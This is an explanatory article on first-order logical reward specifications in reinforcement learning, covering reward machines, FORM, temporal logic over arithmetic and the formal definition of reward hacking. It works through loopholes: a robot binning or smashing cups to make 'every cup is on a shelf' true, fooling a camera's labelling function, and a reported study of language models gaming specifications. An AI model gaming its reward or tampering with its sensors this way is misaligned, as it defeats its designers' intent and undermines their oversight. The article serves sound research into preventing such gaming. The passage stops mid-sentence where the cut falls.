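# Relational logical reward specifications and specification gaming

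## What a relational logical reward is and what it means to game one

A relational logical reward is a reward that depends on whether a formula of first-order logic, the logic of objects and the relations between them, is true. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A household robot, for instance, might earn its reward by making the sentence "every cup is on a shelf" true. People write such rewards to represent what they want, but programs often find ways to collect them that the writer neither wanted nor foresaw. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. Relational logical rewards are more exact than most, which raises the question of whether this makes them harder to game.

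### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns. At any moment its world is in some state, which for the robot is the position of its arm and of everything in the kitchen. When the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy. The standard mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

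The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps is worth 8.1 now. Discounting favours policies that reach rewards sooner. It also keeps the total finite in an endless task. With the same γ, a reward of 10 at every step forever totals 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The discounted sum of rewards along one run is the return, and the average return that a policy π earns over many runs is its value, J(π).

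### From a kitchen to a number

In first-order logic, "every cup is on a shelf" becomes

∀x (cup(x) → ∃y (shelf(y) ∧ on(x,y))).

The formula means that for every object x, if x is a cup, then there exists an object y such that y is a shelf and x is on y. The words cup, shelf and on are predicates, names for properties and relations that are true or false of given objects. A predicate applied to named objects, such as on(cup1, shelf1), is a ground atom. The quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") let one formula cover any number of objects. The arrow restricts the formula to cups, so a kettle on the table does not make it false. *Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs* (Sanner and Boutilier, 2008) uses the same translation for planning problems, where "for all" over one type of object becomes an implication and "there exists" over one type becomes a conjunction. It also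 assumes that at least one object of each type exists, which is not guaranteed in a real kitchen.

Computing a reward from a formula takes several steps, which start with the state of the kitchen and end with the number the agent receives. A small example with two cups, one shelf and one table shows them all.

| Step | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| World state | One cup stands on the shelf, the other on the table |
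| Object list | cup1, cup2, shelf1, table1 |
| Truth of each ground atom | True: cup(cup1), cup(cup2), shelf(shelf1), on(cup1, shelf1), on(cup2, table1). The other 19 are false |
| Truth of the formula | False, because cup2 is on no shelf |
| Number | 0 (a true formula would give 1) |
| Learned policy | Training makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely |

The object list is the set of things over which the quantifiers range. The labelling function is the code or model that decides which atoms are true in a given state. A predicate's grounding is the link between its name and the states in which the labelling function marks it as true. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) attaches first-order formulas to reward machines, which are finite-state machines that track progress through a task. It follows a common convention in which every atom that the labelling function does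 not report counts as false. A relation that a camera fails to detect therefore has the same effect on the reward as a relation that does not hold.

Given the object list and the atoms, the quantifiers expand into conditions on particular objects. With two cups and one shelf, the formula amounts to on(cup1, shelf1) ∧ on(cup2, shelf1). With fifty cups it amounts to fifty such conditions, though the author still writes a single line. This makes the specification much shorter, since even small problems can have many ground atoms. Sanner and Boutilier count 21, and so more than two million combinations of true and false, in a delivery problem with only three boxes, three cities and two trucks.

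The reward value need not be 0 or 1. In another paper by Sanner and Boutilier, *Practical Linear Value-approximation Techniques for First-order MDPs* (2006), the reward is 10 if every truck that is in a city is in its destination city and the agent does nothing, 9 if the trucks are placed that way but the agent acts, and 0 otherwise. The one-point difference is a small penalty for needless action that someone chose and that appears nowhere in the "for all" formula.

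Logic governs only the step from the truth of the atoms to the truth of the formula. That step is exact, so any two correct programs given the same object list and the same atoms will agree. The other steps depend on perception, programming and the choice of numbers. The agent acts on the world state at the top of the chain and can change the reward at the bottom in any way the chain allows, whether or not the kitchen ends up tidy.

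### Gaming, informally and formally

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand anecdotes from researchers, describes the general pattern as a solution that satisfies the letter of a task without solving it as desired. One of its illustrations is close to the cup example. A designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but the reward measures visible clutter, so the robot could hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. In the experiments in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), an action games the specification if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. The paper notes that some writers keep "reward hacking" for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation. It tested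 language models on tasks such as customer service and coding, and every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

Both accounts rest on what somebody intended, and intentions are hard to calculate with. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace the intention with a second reward function. The proxy reward is the one on which the agent trains; the true reward measures what the author wanted. Write J₁ and J₂ for the values that a policy earns under two reward functions. In a given environment, and relative to a given set of policies, the two are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

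J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if at least one change of policy is an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other. If no such change exists, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen never outweighs a room that the proxy counts. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, but that depends on the weights of the things left out, which the author of a proxy generally does not know.

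The same test applies to the cups. Let the proxy reward be 1 if the formula is true at the end of the day and 0 if not. Let the true reward be 1 for each cup on a shelf, minus 2 for each cup lost. Under policy A, the robot shelves one cup and runs out of time with the other still on the table. The formula is false, so the proxy reward is 0, while the true reward is 1. Under policy B, the robot shelves one cup and drops the other into the rubbish, where it is out of the camera's view and no longer on the object list. Every cup on the list is now on a shelf, so the proxy reward is 1, while the true reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Switching from A to B raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable even though the formula is the right one and the logic has no errors.

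Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly all pairs of reward functions are hackable. If the set contains all policies, a pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value. The proof is easiest to follow for policies that may begin with a coin toss. Suppose two rewards, neither constant, never strictly disagree, and take one policy that is best under both and another that is worst under both. A mixture of the two tosses a weighted coin at the start, then plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum under each reward. Any other policy π therefore has the same value as the mixture at some λ = α under the first reward and at some λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between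 them would have a higher value than π under one reward and a lower value under the other, contradicting the assumption that the rewards never strictly disagree. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. A longer proof covers policies without the coin toss.

The theorem holds for finite Markov decision processes whose rewards depend on the current state and action, however the reward is written. Once the labelling function is fixed, a formula about cups is also a function from states to numbers. Writing a reward in first-order logic therefore cannot by itself make it unhackable, unless the formula already ranks all behaviour exactly as its author would. At most, it could leave fewer loopholes, or leave ones that training seldom reaches or that people can find.

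The strict definition leaves room for such an advantage. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. They are much less concerned about such behaviour when it is complex, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. Simple behaviour of the same kind does worry them, because it can appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before the true reward falls with further training. A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under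 that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By that standard, a robot that ends up binning cups has hacked its reward if the owner would have done better with the reference behaviour, but a robot has not hacked its reward if it merely overlooks a slightly nicer arrangement.

Corrupting the sensor input is a borderline case of gaming that matters a good deal for logical rewards. An agent might leave the cups alone and interfere with the camera, so that the labelling function outputs on(cup2, shelf1) when the cup is somewhere else. Some authors call this reward tampering and distinguish it from gaming. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if its effects show up in the state. The broader usage is more practical for a reward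 that passes through a labelling function, since fooling a predicate test is hard to distinguish from exploiting a bad one.

### Logic in the policy and logic in the reward

Researchers brought logic into reinforcement learning to solve other problems. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) studied an agent that had to learn a policy for the blocks world, a toy planning problem, without knowing the effects of its actions. Describing situations by their structure let the agent abstract from the particular goal and reuse what it had learned in new and more complex situations. *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs* (Boutilier, Reiter and Price, 2001) showed how to compute an optimal policy for a decision process described in logic without listing its states. The algorithm produces formulas that divide the states only where the value or the best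 action differs.

The delivery problem that Sanner and Boutilier use to explain this method has such a solution. The reward is 10 at each step if some box is in Paris, and γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is a short list of rules. If some box is in Paris, the policy does nothing, which is worth 100, the discounted sum of 10 at every step. Otherwise, if a box is on a truck in Paris, the policy unloads it. Unloading succeeds with probability 0.9, so the value V of this situation satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × V), which gives about 89. Further rules cover driving and loading. The same list works for any number of boxes, which is the kind of generality the field wanted. The illustration that accompanies the problem gives the goal as bringing all the boxes to Paris, but the simplified reward requires only one, so the optimal policy stops after the first. This is harmless in a textbook example,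 but anyone who used that reward and wanted all the boxes delivered would get the same policy.

This early work on first-order decision processes wrote the reward as a logical formula, but much of the research that followed used logic for other parts of the problem. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, describe relational reinforcement learning as using first-order logic for states, actions and policies, with a reward structure unknown to the agent. They regard writing the reward and the transitions in logic as a limitation, since both are hard to express that way for complex tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* also takes what it calls a policy-language approach, and treats the reward mainly as a signal so sparse that an untrained agent rarely receives it. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the challenges that relational methods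 were meant to address, including generalisation across objects, transfer between tasks and the use of prior knowledge, but does not include protection against a badly written reward.

A logical policy contains rules such as "go right if the agent is left of a ladder". Such rules make behaviour easier to read and narrow what the agent can do. Narrowing can help in principle, because Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, and any true reward, some non-constant proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. But this doesn't show that the proxy already in use is unhackable. Writing the policy as rules doesn't change the reward, and training still optimises the rules for it.

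An experiment with Atari games shows how little protection this can give. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose policies combine logical rules with a neural network, and recorded each agent's return and how often per game it reached the main goal. In Seaquest the goal is to rescue six divers, but defeating enemies also brings reward. BlendRL, the agent with hand-written predicates, had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed the rescue. Two versions of GRAIL, which learns its predicates, completed it about once per game (1.05 and 0.87 times) with returns of only 334 and 868. In Kangaroo, however, BlendRL reached the goal 3.48 times per game, while the agent with the highest return reached it 0.79 times. These are averages over three training runs, and because the policies are part neural network, the results cannot show which part led the agents to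 pursue points over the goal. They show that an agent can have readable logical rules in its policy and still collect its reward in a way that bypasses the goal. The experiment tested logical policies with an ordinary game score as the reward, so it does not show whether a logical formula in place of that score would have done better.

### Three possible answers

Relational logical rewards may be gamed less. When a reward gives points for each small step, an agent can score more by repeating the step. Skalse and colleagues cite the boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. A formula that is true only when every cup is on a shelf gives no points for partial progress, and it covers cups that its author never thought of. Showing that such formulas are gamed less would require training agents on both kinds of reward for the same task and independently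 measuring how well they did what the author wanted.

A more modest claim is that these rewards have as many loopholes as any other, but that people can find the loopholes before training begins. Because a formula has an exact meaning, a program can search for states in which the formula is true but something the author cares about is false. The binned cup is one such state, but a search can find it only if the model of the kitchen includes bins and lets a cup leave the object list, and if someone has stated that lost cups are bad.

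The pessimistic answer is that the agent games the labelling function and the object list instead of the formula. On this view, the formula stays clean because the difficult part of the specification has moved into predicates such as "on", which in practice is a distance threshold or a trained classifier. Shindo and colleagues point out that when an agent learns its predicates from reward alone, nothing in the learning process prevents it from swapping "left" and "right". The pessimistic answer is compatible with the modest one, since a checker could certify the formula while the agent exploits the predicate. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that there is less gaming, unless predicates such as "on" are easier to get right than the rewards they replace.

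## From a formula about objects to a reward signal

During training, a program recomputes the reward at every step. For a formula about a single moment, such as "every cup is on a shelf", it repeats the steps of the kitchen example. Many tasks also involve order. Suppose an agent on a grid must visit all yellow checkpoints and then any blue one. When it reaches a blue checkpoint, a formula about its current position cannot determine whether it has already visited the yellow ones. A reward that depends on the past in this way is non-Markovian, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms cannot handle it directly. The usual remedy is to give the reward a small memory.

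### Reward machines

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduces the reward machine, which provides that memory. In one example, a robot in an office must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any of the decorations on the floor. The machine for this task has four states. It starts in u₀, moves to u₁ when the robot reaches the coffee, and then moves to u₃ when the robot reaches the office, which gives a reward of 1. If the robot steps on a decoration before delivering the coffee, the machine moves to u₂, where no reward is possible.

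Formally, a reward machine reads a set P of propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". It has four parts:

- a finite set U of machine states;
- an initial machine state u₀;
- a state-transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that are true now, and gives the next machine state;
- a reward-transition function δᵣ, which takes the old and the new machine state and gives a reward function over the environment's states and actions.

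In a simple reward machine, δᵣ gives a fixed number for each transition, as in the coffee example. The labelling function L is separate from the machine, and L(s) is the set of propositions it marks as true in state s.

In each training step, the agent acts and the environment moves from state s to s′. The labelling function computes L(s′), the machine moves from u to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and the agent receives the reward for that transition. The agent then chooses its next action based on the pair (s′, u′). The reward is Markovian again over these pairs, because u′ records everything about the past that matters for the reward. The hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues therefore still applies, since finitely many environment states give finitely many pairs.

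Reward machines can represent any Markovian reward with a single state. They can also represent rewards that depend on the history, provided that regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, can describe the relevant differences between histories. They cannot keep an unlimited count, because they have only finitely many states.

Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted agents to learn faster. An agent can't see the structure of a conventional reward function, but a reward machine shows it that the coffee task has two stages. Their algorithm learns separate value estimates for each machine state. After every real step, it updates all of them using the reward the machine would have given from each state. In the office world, the algorithm quickly learned optimal policies for four tasks, while the hierarchical methods they compared it with converged on worse ones.

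### The cost of naming every checkpoint

The propositions in an ordinary reward machine have no internal structure, so "the agent is on checkpoint 0" and "the agent is on checkpoint 1" are unrelated symbols. Nothing in the machine records that both checkpoints are yellow. To express "all yellow checkpoints", the machine must track each one separately.

Ardon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which checkpoints 0 and 1 are yellow and checkpoints 4 and 5 are blue. The task is to visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then a goal cell. The propositional machine needs states for "no yellow checkpoint yet", "only 0", "only 1", "both" and "blue done", plus a final state. It has seven edges, including one for each blue checkpoint.

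A third yellow checkpoint doubles the first part of the machine, from four states to the eight that Ardon and colleagues draw. Visiting n checkpoints in any order requires a state for each subset already visited, or 2ⁿ states, and an edge for each way of adding one more checkpoint to a subset, or n·2ⁿ⁻¹ edges. Six yellow checkpoints therefore need 64 states and 192 edges. The machine also fits only one grid, so if someone paints another checkpoint yellow, the old machine does not track it.

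### Quantifiers on the edges

A first-order reward machine (FORM) labels its edges with formulas that can contain quantifiers. For the same task, it has four states in a row, connected by edges labelled ∀X.yellow(X), ∃X.blue(X) and the proposition *goal*, in that order. The machine stays this size no matter how many checkpoints of each colour the grid contains.

The language has three kinds of basic formula: propositions such as goal, ground atoms such as blue(o4), and quantified atoms such as ∃X.blue(X). These can be combined with "not", "and" and "or". Each quantifier applies to a single predicate, so the kitchen formula, in which "there exists a shelf" is nested inside "for every cup", is not in the language. Using FORM for the kitchen would require a labelling function that reports a predicate such as "shelved", which would move part of the logic into that function.

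The predicates' names are also slightly misleading. The labelling function returns the contents of the agent's cell, so yellow(o1) is true only while the agent is on checkpoint o1. Here ∀X.yellow(X) means that the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint, whereas in standard logic it would mean that everything is yellow.

The agent can stand on only one checkpoint at a time, so the atoms for two yellow checkpoints are never true together. FORM therefore keeps a buffer, B = [Oₜ₋ₖ, …, Oₜ], which holds every observation since the machine entered its current state. Each observation is the set of atoms that were true at one step. The buffer satisfies a formula under these rules:

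- A proposition or ground atom holds if it is in the latest observation, Oₜ.
- ∃X.P(X) holds if P is true of at least one object in the latest observation.
- ∀X.P(X) holds if every ground instance of P appears somewhere in the buffer, in any order.
- ¬ψ holds if the buffer does not satisfy ψ, and ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ holds if it satisfies both parts.

At each step, the program adds the new observation to the buffer and checks the formulas on the edges leaving the current state. If one holds, the machine follows that edge and empties the buffer. If two edges lead from the same state to different states, their formulas must be mutually exclusive, so the next state is never ambiguous. The table shows one run of the example.

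| Agent reaches | Contents of the buffer | Formula on the next edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow 0 | yellow 0 | ∀X.yellow(X) | False, yellow 1 is missing |
| Blue 4 | yellow 0, blue 4 | ∀X.yellow(X) | False |
| Yellow 1 | yellow 0, blue 4, yellow 1 | ∀X.yellow(X) | True, the buffer empties |
| Blue 5 | blue 5 | ∃X.blue(X) | True, the buffer empties |
| Goal | goal | goal | True, the reward is 1 |

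The early visit to blue 4 earns nothing, because "exists" is evaluated only on the present state. "For all" is evaluated over everything since the last transition. This suits checkpoints, since a visit can't be undone, but it would suit cups less well. If a robot put each cup on the shelf and then took it off, every "shelved" atom would have appeared in the buffer, and ∀X.shelved(X) would hold with all the cups back on the table. Someone who read only the formula, and not the rules for evaluating it, would miss this.

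The buffer also reintroduces a dependence on the past, since the right action depends on which yellow checkpoints remain. Ardon and colleagues solve this by adding one bit to the agent's input for each atom that the "for all" formula needs. Six yellow checkpoints give six bits and therefore 64 possible patterns, as many as the propositional machine has states. Moving these combinations from the specification to the policy's input makes them less of a problem, because a single neural network can share what it learns across the patterns, while the propositional version trains a separate policy for every machine state.

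### Three tasks on a grid

To test the approach, Ardon and colleagues had programs learn both the machine and the policies. They used inductive logic programming to learn the machines, which searches for rules that fit recorded runs. Each search was limited to one hour and each episode to 3,000 steps, and the experiments used 12 random seeds. Completing the task earned a reward of 1. The table compares first-order with propositional learning, and its state counts include final states.

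| Task | First-order states | Propositional states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 3 | 5 | Both found a correct machine; the first-order method learned its policies much faster |
| Visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, and never touch lava | 4 | 4 | Very similar performance |
| Visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | 5 | 7 | The first-order method matched a hand-written machine; the propositional search timed out |

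On the first task, a standard algorithm without memory failed. A version with a recurrent network, which can carry information from step to step, soon reached a high return but never found the best policy. The second task contains "there exists" but no "for all", and the first-order machine had no fewer states than the propositional one. The speed-up on the first task therefore seems to come from "for all", which reduces the number of states and so the number of policies to train.

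The timeout on the third task is the clearest difference between the two methods, but it happened during the search for a machine. A propositional machine with seven states and eight edges is small enough to write by hand, and an agent could easily train on it. The result shows that quantifiers make specifications easier to learn from examples, but it reveals little about how an agent behaves once it has one.

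The researchers also tested the machine from the first task on grids with four and six yellow checkpoints. The machine and its formula needed no change, but the agents needed more training. When the researchers kept the policy for walking to the goal and retrained only the one for collecting yellow checkpoints, the agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch. When they retrained all the policies from the same starting point, the advantage was only marginal with six checkpoints. A single policy for the whole machine did not transfer successfully.

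### Formulas over numbers and identifiers

FORM takes the labelling function as given. That function is easy to write for a grid, because the program already stores which cell the agent occupies. But the state of a car or a robot arm is a list of numbers, and somebody must decide which numbers count as "at the checkpoint". Usually that decision is written in separate code. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) moved it into the formula.

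Their starting point is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The three main ones are X ("at the next step"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"). In the standard version for finite runs, the basic statements are bare propositions. Linear temporal logic modulo theories replaces these with first-order formulas whose symbols have a meaning fixed by a theory, such as arithmetic over the real numbers. For a warehouse robot that has to find a certain box, the condition might be

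(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10.

The robot must be within distance r of the point (xₒ, yₒ), the object's identifier must be H123, and its weight must be below 10. The weight is 0 when the robot carries nothing. Position, identifier and weight are different types of data, and without the theories each would need its own hand-written test.

The full logic includes lookahead operators, which compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step, as in "x is larger at the next step than it is now". When these operators are combined with quantifiers and temporal operators, there may be no procedure that can decide whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable, even if the theory on its own is decidable. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove lookahead. They keep the next-step operator X, so a formula can still put subtasks in order, but each first-order condition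 now concerns a single moment. They argue that comparing values across steps is neither natural nor useful for rewards, but this may be too strong. "The robot must not jolt the cup" is a reasonable requirement about a change between two steps, and without lookahead, the logic can express it only if the state already includes a variable such as the cup's speed.

Without lookahead, a formula turns into a reward machine in a few mechanical steps. The simplest of the parking tasks requires a car to pass a point A and then reach a point G:

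F((x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ X F((x − 0.2)² + (y − 0.08)² < 0.03²)).

The program first replaces each arithmetic condition with a letter, which gives F(p ∧ X F q). Existing software converts this ordinary temporal formula into an automaton with three states: waiting for A, waiting for G, and done. During training, an SMT solver inserts the current values of x and y into the two conditions and reports which letters are true. If the car is at (−0.19, −0.07), the left side of the first condition is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. This is below 0.03² = 0.0009, so p is true and the automaton moves on. The automaton keeps track of the order, so the solver never has to deal with time. The result is a simple reward machine with the solver as its labelling function.

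The designer of such a reward writes a formula and a few constants instead of programming the tests. This may also make loopholes easier to detect, because the tolerance of 0.03 is in the formula, where a reader or a checking program can examine it, rather than hidden in separate code. However, the solver treats x and y as correct, which they are in a simulator. On a real car they would come from sensors, and the solver would label a wrong position without any sign of the error.

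The quantifiers in this logic range over the values in the chosen theory. In arithmetic these are numbers, as in "for every y there is a z smaller than y". With a theory of databases or relations, they could be objects such as cups and shelves. The experiments use only arithmetic and no quantifiers, so they test whether an agent can learn from rewards that combine arithmetic with order in time. They don't test rewards that quantify over objects.

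### Learning to park

The parking environment simulates a car in an empty lot. Its state consists of six numbers for position, velocity and heading, and the agent controls the throttle and steering. Olivieri and colleagues wrote four tasks. In the first, the car passes checkpoint A and then reaches G. The second adds checkpoint B and lets the car pass A and B in either order. In the third, the car passes only checkpoint A and ends in a specific parking space with a required heading. The fourth combines both checkpoints with the parking space.

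In each case the agent earns a reward only for completing the formula, which an untrained agent almost never does by chance. Two techniques address this problem of sparse rewards by adding artificial experience to the training data. The first, counterfactual experience for reward machines (CRM), copies each recorded step once for every automaton state and recomputes the reward. If the car passes G before visiting A, the agent can therefore still learn how to reach G. The second, hindsight experience replay (HER), treats the final state of a failed run as if it had been the goal. The experiments compared a standard learning algorithm alone, with CRM, with HER, and with both, using 20 independent runs for each method.

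The algorithm alone fell behind on most tasks and failed completely on the two that end in a parking space. CRM kept up with the best methods on the first two tasks but fell behind when the goal was hard to find, especially on the third. Results for HER were mixed. The combination was at or near the top on every task, and on the fourth it was the only method that learned a successful policy. In a second environment, where a two-jointed robot arm had to move its hand through a series of positions, no method was best on all three tasks, but the combination learned faster on two of them.

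These success rates measure whether the car satisfied the formula, and the formula for parking is loose. With θ for the car's heading, it requires

|x − 0.18| + 0.2|y − 0.14| + 0.02|sin θ| + 0.02|cos θ − 1| < 0.0144.

Because the last two terms have small weights, a car in exactly the right position passes even when it is turned by 33 degrees. The formula also leaves out velocity, although the state includes it, so a car that crosses the space at speed counts as parked. A success rate based on this formula therefore cannot distinguish good parking from driving through the space at an angle. These gaps show that an explicit formula can still have loopholes, but both are easy to see once the condition is written out, which supports the idea that explicit formulas make loopholes easier to find.

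### Conditions on the raw state, and goals made of atoms

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, also do without a separate labelling function. The edges of their machines carry arithmetic conditions on the raw state, such as 5 ≤ x < 6. They object that FORM would need a predefined atom for this interval. When both kinds of machine were supplied in advance, their algorithm produced the same results as the ordinary reward machine algorithm under the same random seeds. They had expected this, since naming each condition and computing it in a labelling function turns one set-up into the other. Removing the labelling function therefore changes who writes the tests and where, but not the reward. When a program had to find the conditions in a continuous version of the office world, some boundaries were off by up to 0.002 in a space 15 units wide. The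 agent still performed well, although the learned reward differed from the real one in the thin strips between the learned and true boundaries.

Their conditions concern coordinates, not objects. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) defines goals over objects. Each goal is a set of ground atoms, such as on(b1, b2) and on(b2, b3) for a tower of three blocks. The agent receives −1 at every step until all the atoms are true. As in the parking experiments, the agent learns from failed runs by replacing the goal, and the paper compares three ways to choose the replacement. The first uses the whole final state. The second uses the largest part of the original goal that the agent achieved. The third, called lifted, replaces the names of the blocks with variables, so a tower of the right shape counts even if it is made of the wrong blocks.

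The three methods solved 51.0%, 82.4% and 78.6% of 1,500 test problems, most of them much larger than those in training. These figures use the best of ten trained models for each method and type of problem, selected on separate validation problems. With both the second and third methods, models trained on towers of up to 14 blocks solved all 100 test problems with 20 to 50 blocks. The variables were needed in a maze whose goal was a single location. That goal is a single atom with no smaller part to achieve, so the second method found no successful run in 120 hours of training, while the lifted method learned to solve every test maze.

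Some of the failures show what can go wrong when an agent trains on a substitute for the real goal. In one domain, the agent makes snacks for children, some of whom cannot eat gluten. If it uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early, it can never finish. But by then it has fed some children, so the run counts as a success for the smaller goal, and the training data contain nothing about avoiding the dead end. In another domain, a truck has to bring all packages to one place, but most models learned to deliver just one. This is close to specification gaming, because the agent learned to do well on an easier target, meant to help it, at the expense of the full goal. It is not quite the same, because the final test still used the full goal and recorded these runs as failures.

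### What the experiments measured

None of these experiments measured gaming. Toro Icarte and colleagues and Krug and Neider report how much of the available reward the agent collects during training. Ardon and colleagues report returns and the speed of transfer to larger grids. Olivieri and colleagues report success rates and rewards, and Ståhlberg and Geffner report the share of problems solved and solution length. All of these figures come from the reward or goal that defined the task. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the experiments have a proxy reward but no separate true reward, so an agent that exploited a badly written formula would score very well.

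The environments also give agents little to exploit. On the checkpoint grid, the labelling function is exact, the agent cannot move or hide a checkpoint, and the whole intended task is to visit the checkpoints. Good results there show that agents can learn from first-order rewards, but not that the same agents would behave as intended in a kitchen, where cups can break and cameras can miss them.

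### Renamed objects and larger numbers

If a formula contains no names of particular objects, logic guarantees that its truth does not depend on which object has which name. For example, swapping the names cup1 and cup2 in every atom turns on(cup1, shelf1) into on(cup2, shelf1) and vice versa, but it does not change whether "Every cup is on a shelf" is true.

The same holds for any one-to-one renaming of the object list, and the proof is by induction on the formula's structure. An atom about certain objects is true before the renaming exactly when the matching atom about the renamed objects is true afterwards. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth of their parts, so they preserve this equivalence. A quantifier ranges over the entire object list, and renaming changes only the order of the objects. The argument extends to a reward machine if the same renaming applies to every observation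 in a run.

Naming a single object in the formula is enough to break the guarantee. The first grid task mentions only colours, so swapping two yellow checkpoints doesn't affect the reward. But swapping checkpoint 7, which the third task mentions by name, with another checkpoint of the same colour changes which runs succeed.

The second benefit is that a single line with "for all" covers any number of cups, including one that someone buys next week, as long as that cup gets onto the object list. Together, the two benefits rule out a mistake that is possible with fifty separate conditions, where the writer may forget or mistype one and the robot can then neglect that cup without losing any reward.

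Both properties depend on the atoms that the labelling function reports. If a camera recognises china cups better than glass ones, the labelling function treats the two kinds differently before the formula is evaluated. The formula also cannot favour a family heirloom over a paper cup unless a predicate distinguishes them. When the labelling function does treat all cups alike, it makes the same mistakes about all of them. If a robot can make on(cup1, shelf1) true by leaning the cup against the shelf, it can do the same with the other forty-nine cups.

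## Loopholes in the formula itself

An agent can collect its reward without tidying up even if the labelling function never makes a mistake and the object list contains exactly what is in the kitchen. In that case, a cup leaning against the shelf does not count as shelved, and a cup in the rubbish stays on the list. But the formula can still be true in states its author never considered.

### No cups left

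An implication "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so an agent can satisfy it by making Q true or by making P false. For "every cup is on a shelf", the robot can put each cup on a shelf or smash it. Shards are not a cup, so a correct labelling function stops reporting cup(cup1) after that cup is smashed, and the formula no longer puts any condition on that object. If the robot smashes every cup, no conditions remain and the "for all" statement is true, which logicians call vacuous truth.

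Training may well favour breaking the cups over shelving them. Suppose the robot needs five steps to shelve a cup but only one to push it off the table, and it receives a reward of 1 as soon as the formula is true. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, shelving both cups gives a discounted reward of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while breaking both gives 0.9² = 0.81.

A simple repair is to require that a cup exists:

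∃x cup(x) ∧ ∀x (cup(x) → ∃y (shelf(y) ∧ on(x,y))).

The robot must then keep one cup, but in a kitchen with fifty it can smash the other forty-nine. A better repair ties the formula to the start of the day. If cup₀(x) means that x was a cup then, the formula becomes

∀x (cup₀(x) → cup(x) ∧ ∃y (shelf(y) ∧ on(x,y))).

The robot cannot change which objects were cups this morning, so smashing a cup now makes the formula false. *Acting on information* (Golden, 1999) describes a planning language with the same rule, in which "if A, then B" means that if A is true before the plan runs, B must be true afterwards. In Golden's example, a user wants a file that lists everyone who has sent a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. Deleting the messages does not achieve this goal. Golden chose the rule because a request for information concerns a particular moment, but it also prevents this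 kind of gaming.

The repair has its own problems. It ignores cups that arrive during the day, and adding the original formula back would cover them but also let the robot smash them. If a guest breaks a cup at breakfast, the robot can't earn the reward until the next morning, so it gains by keeping guests away from the cups.

Golden also points out that a one-way implication permits too much, since a file listing everyone who ever wrote to the user would meet the goal too. In the stricter two-way version, an address is in the file if and only if its owner sent such a message. That would require removing any address the user had blocked for some other reason. In the kitchen, a two-way formula would make the robot clear the plates off the shelves.

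Vacuous truth also affects FORM, the first-order reward machines of Ardon and colleagues. They do not discuss a "for all" about a property that no object has, so what follows is a derivation from their published code and not a result they report. For a property p, the code has three rules that matter here:

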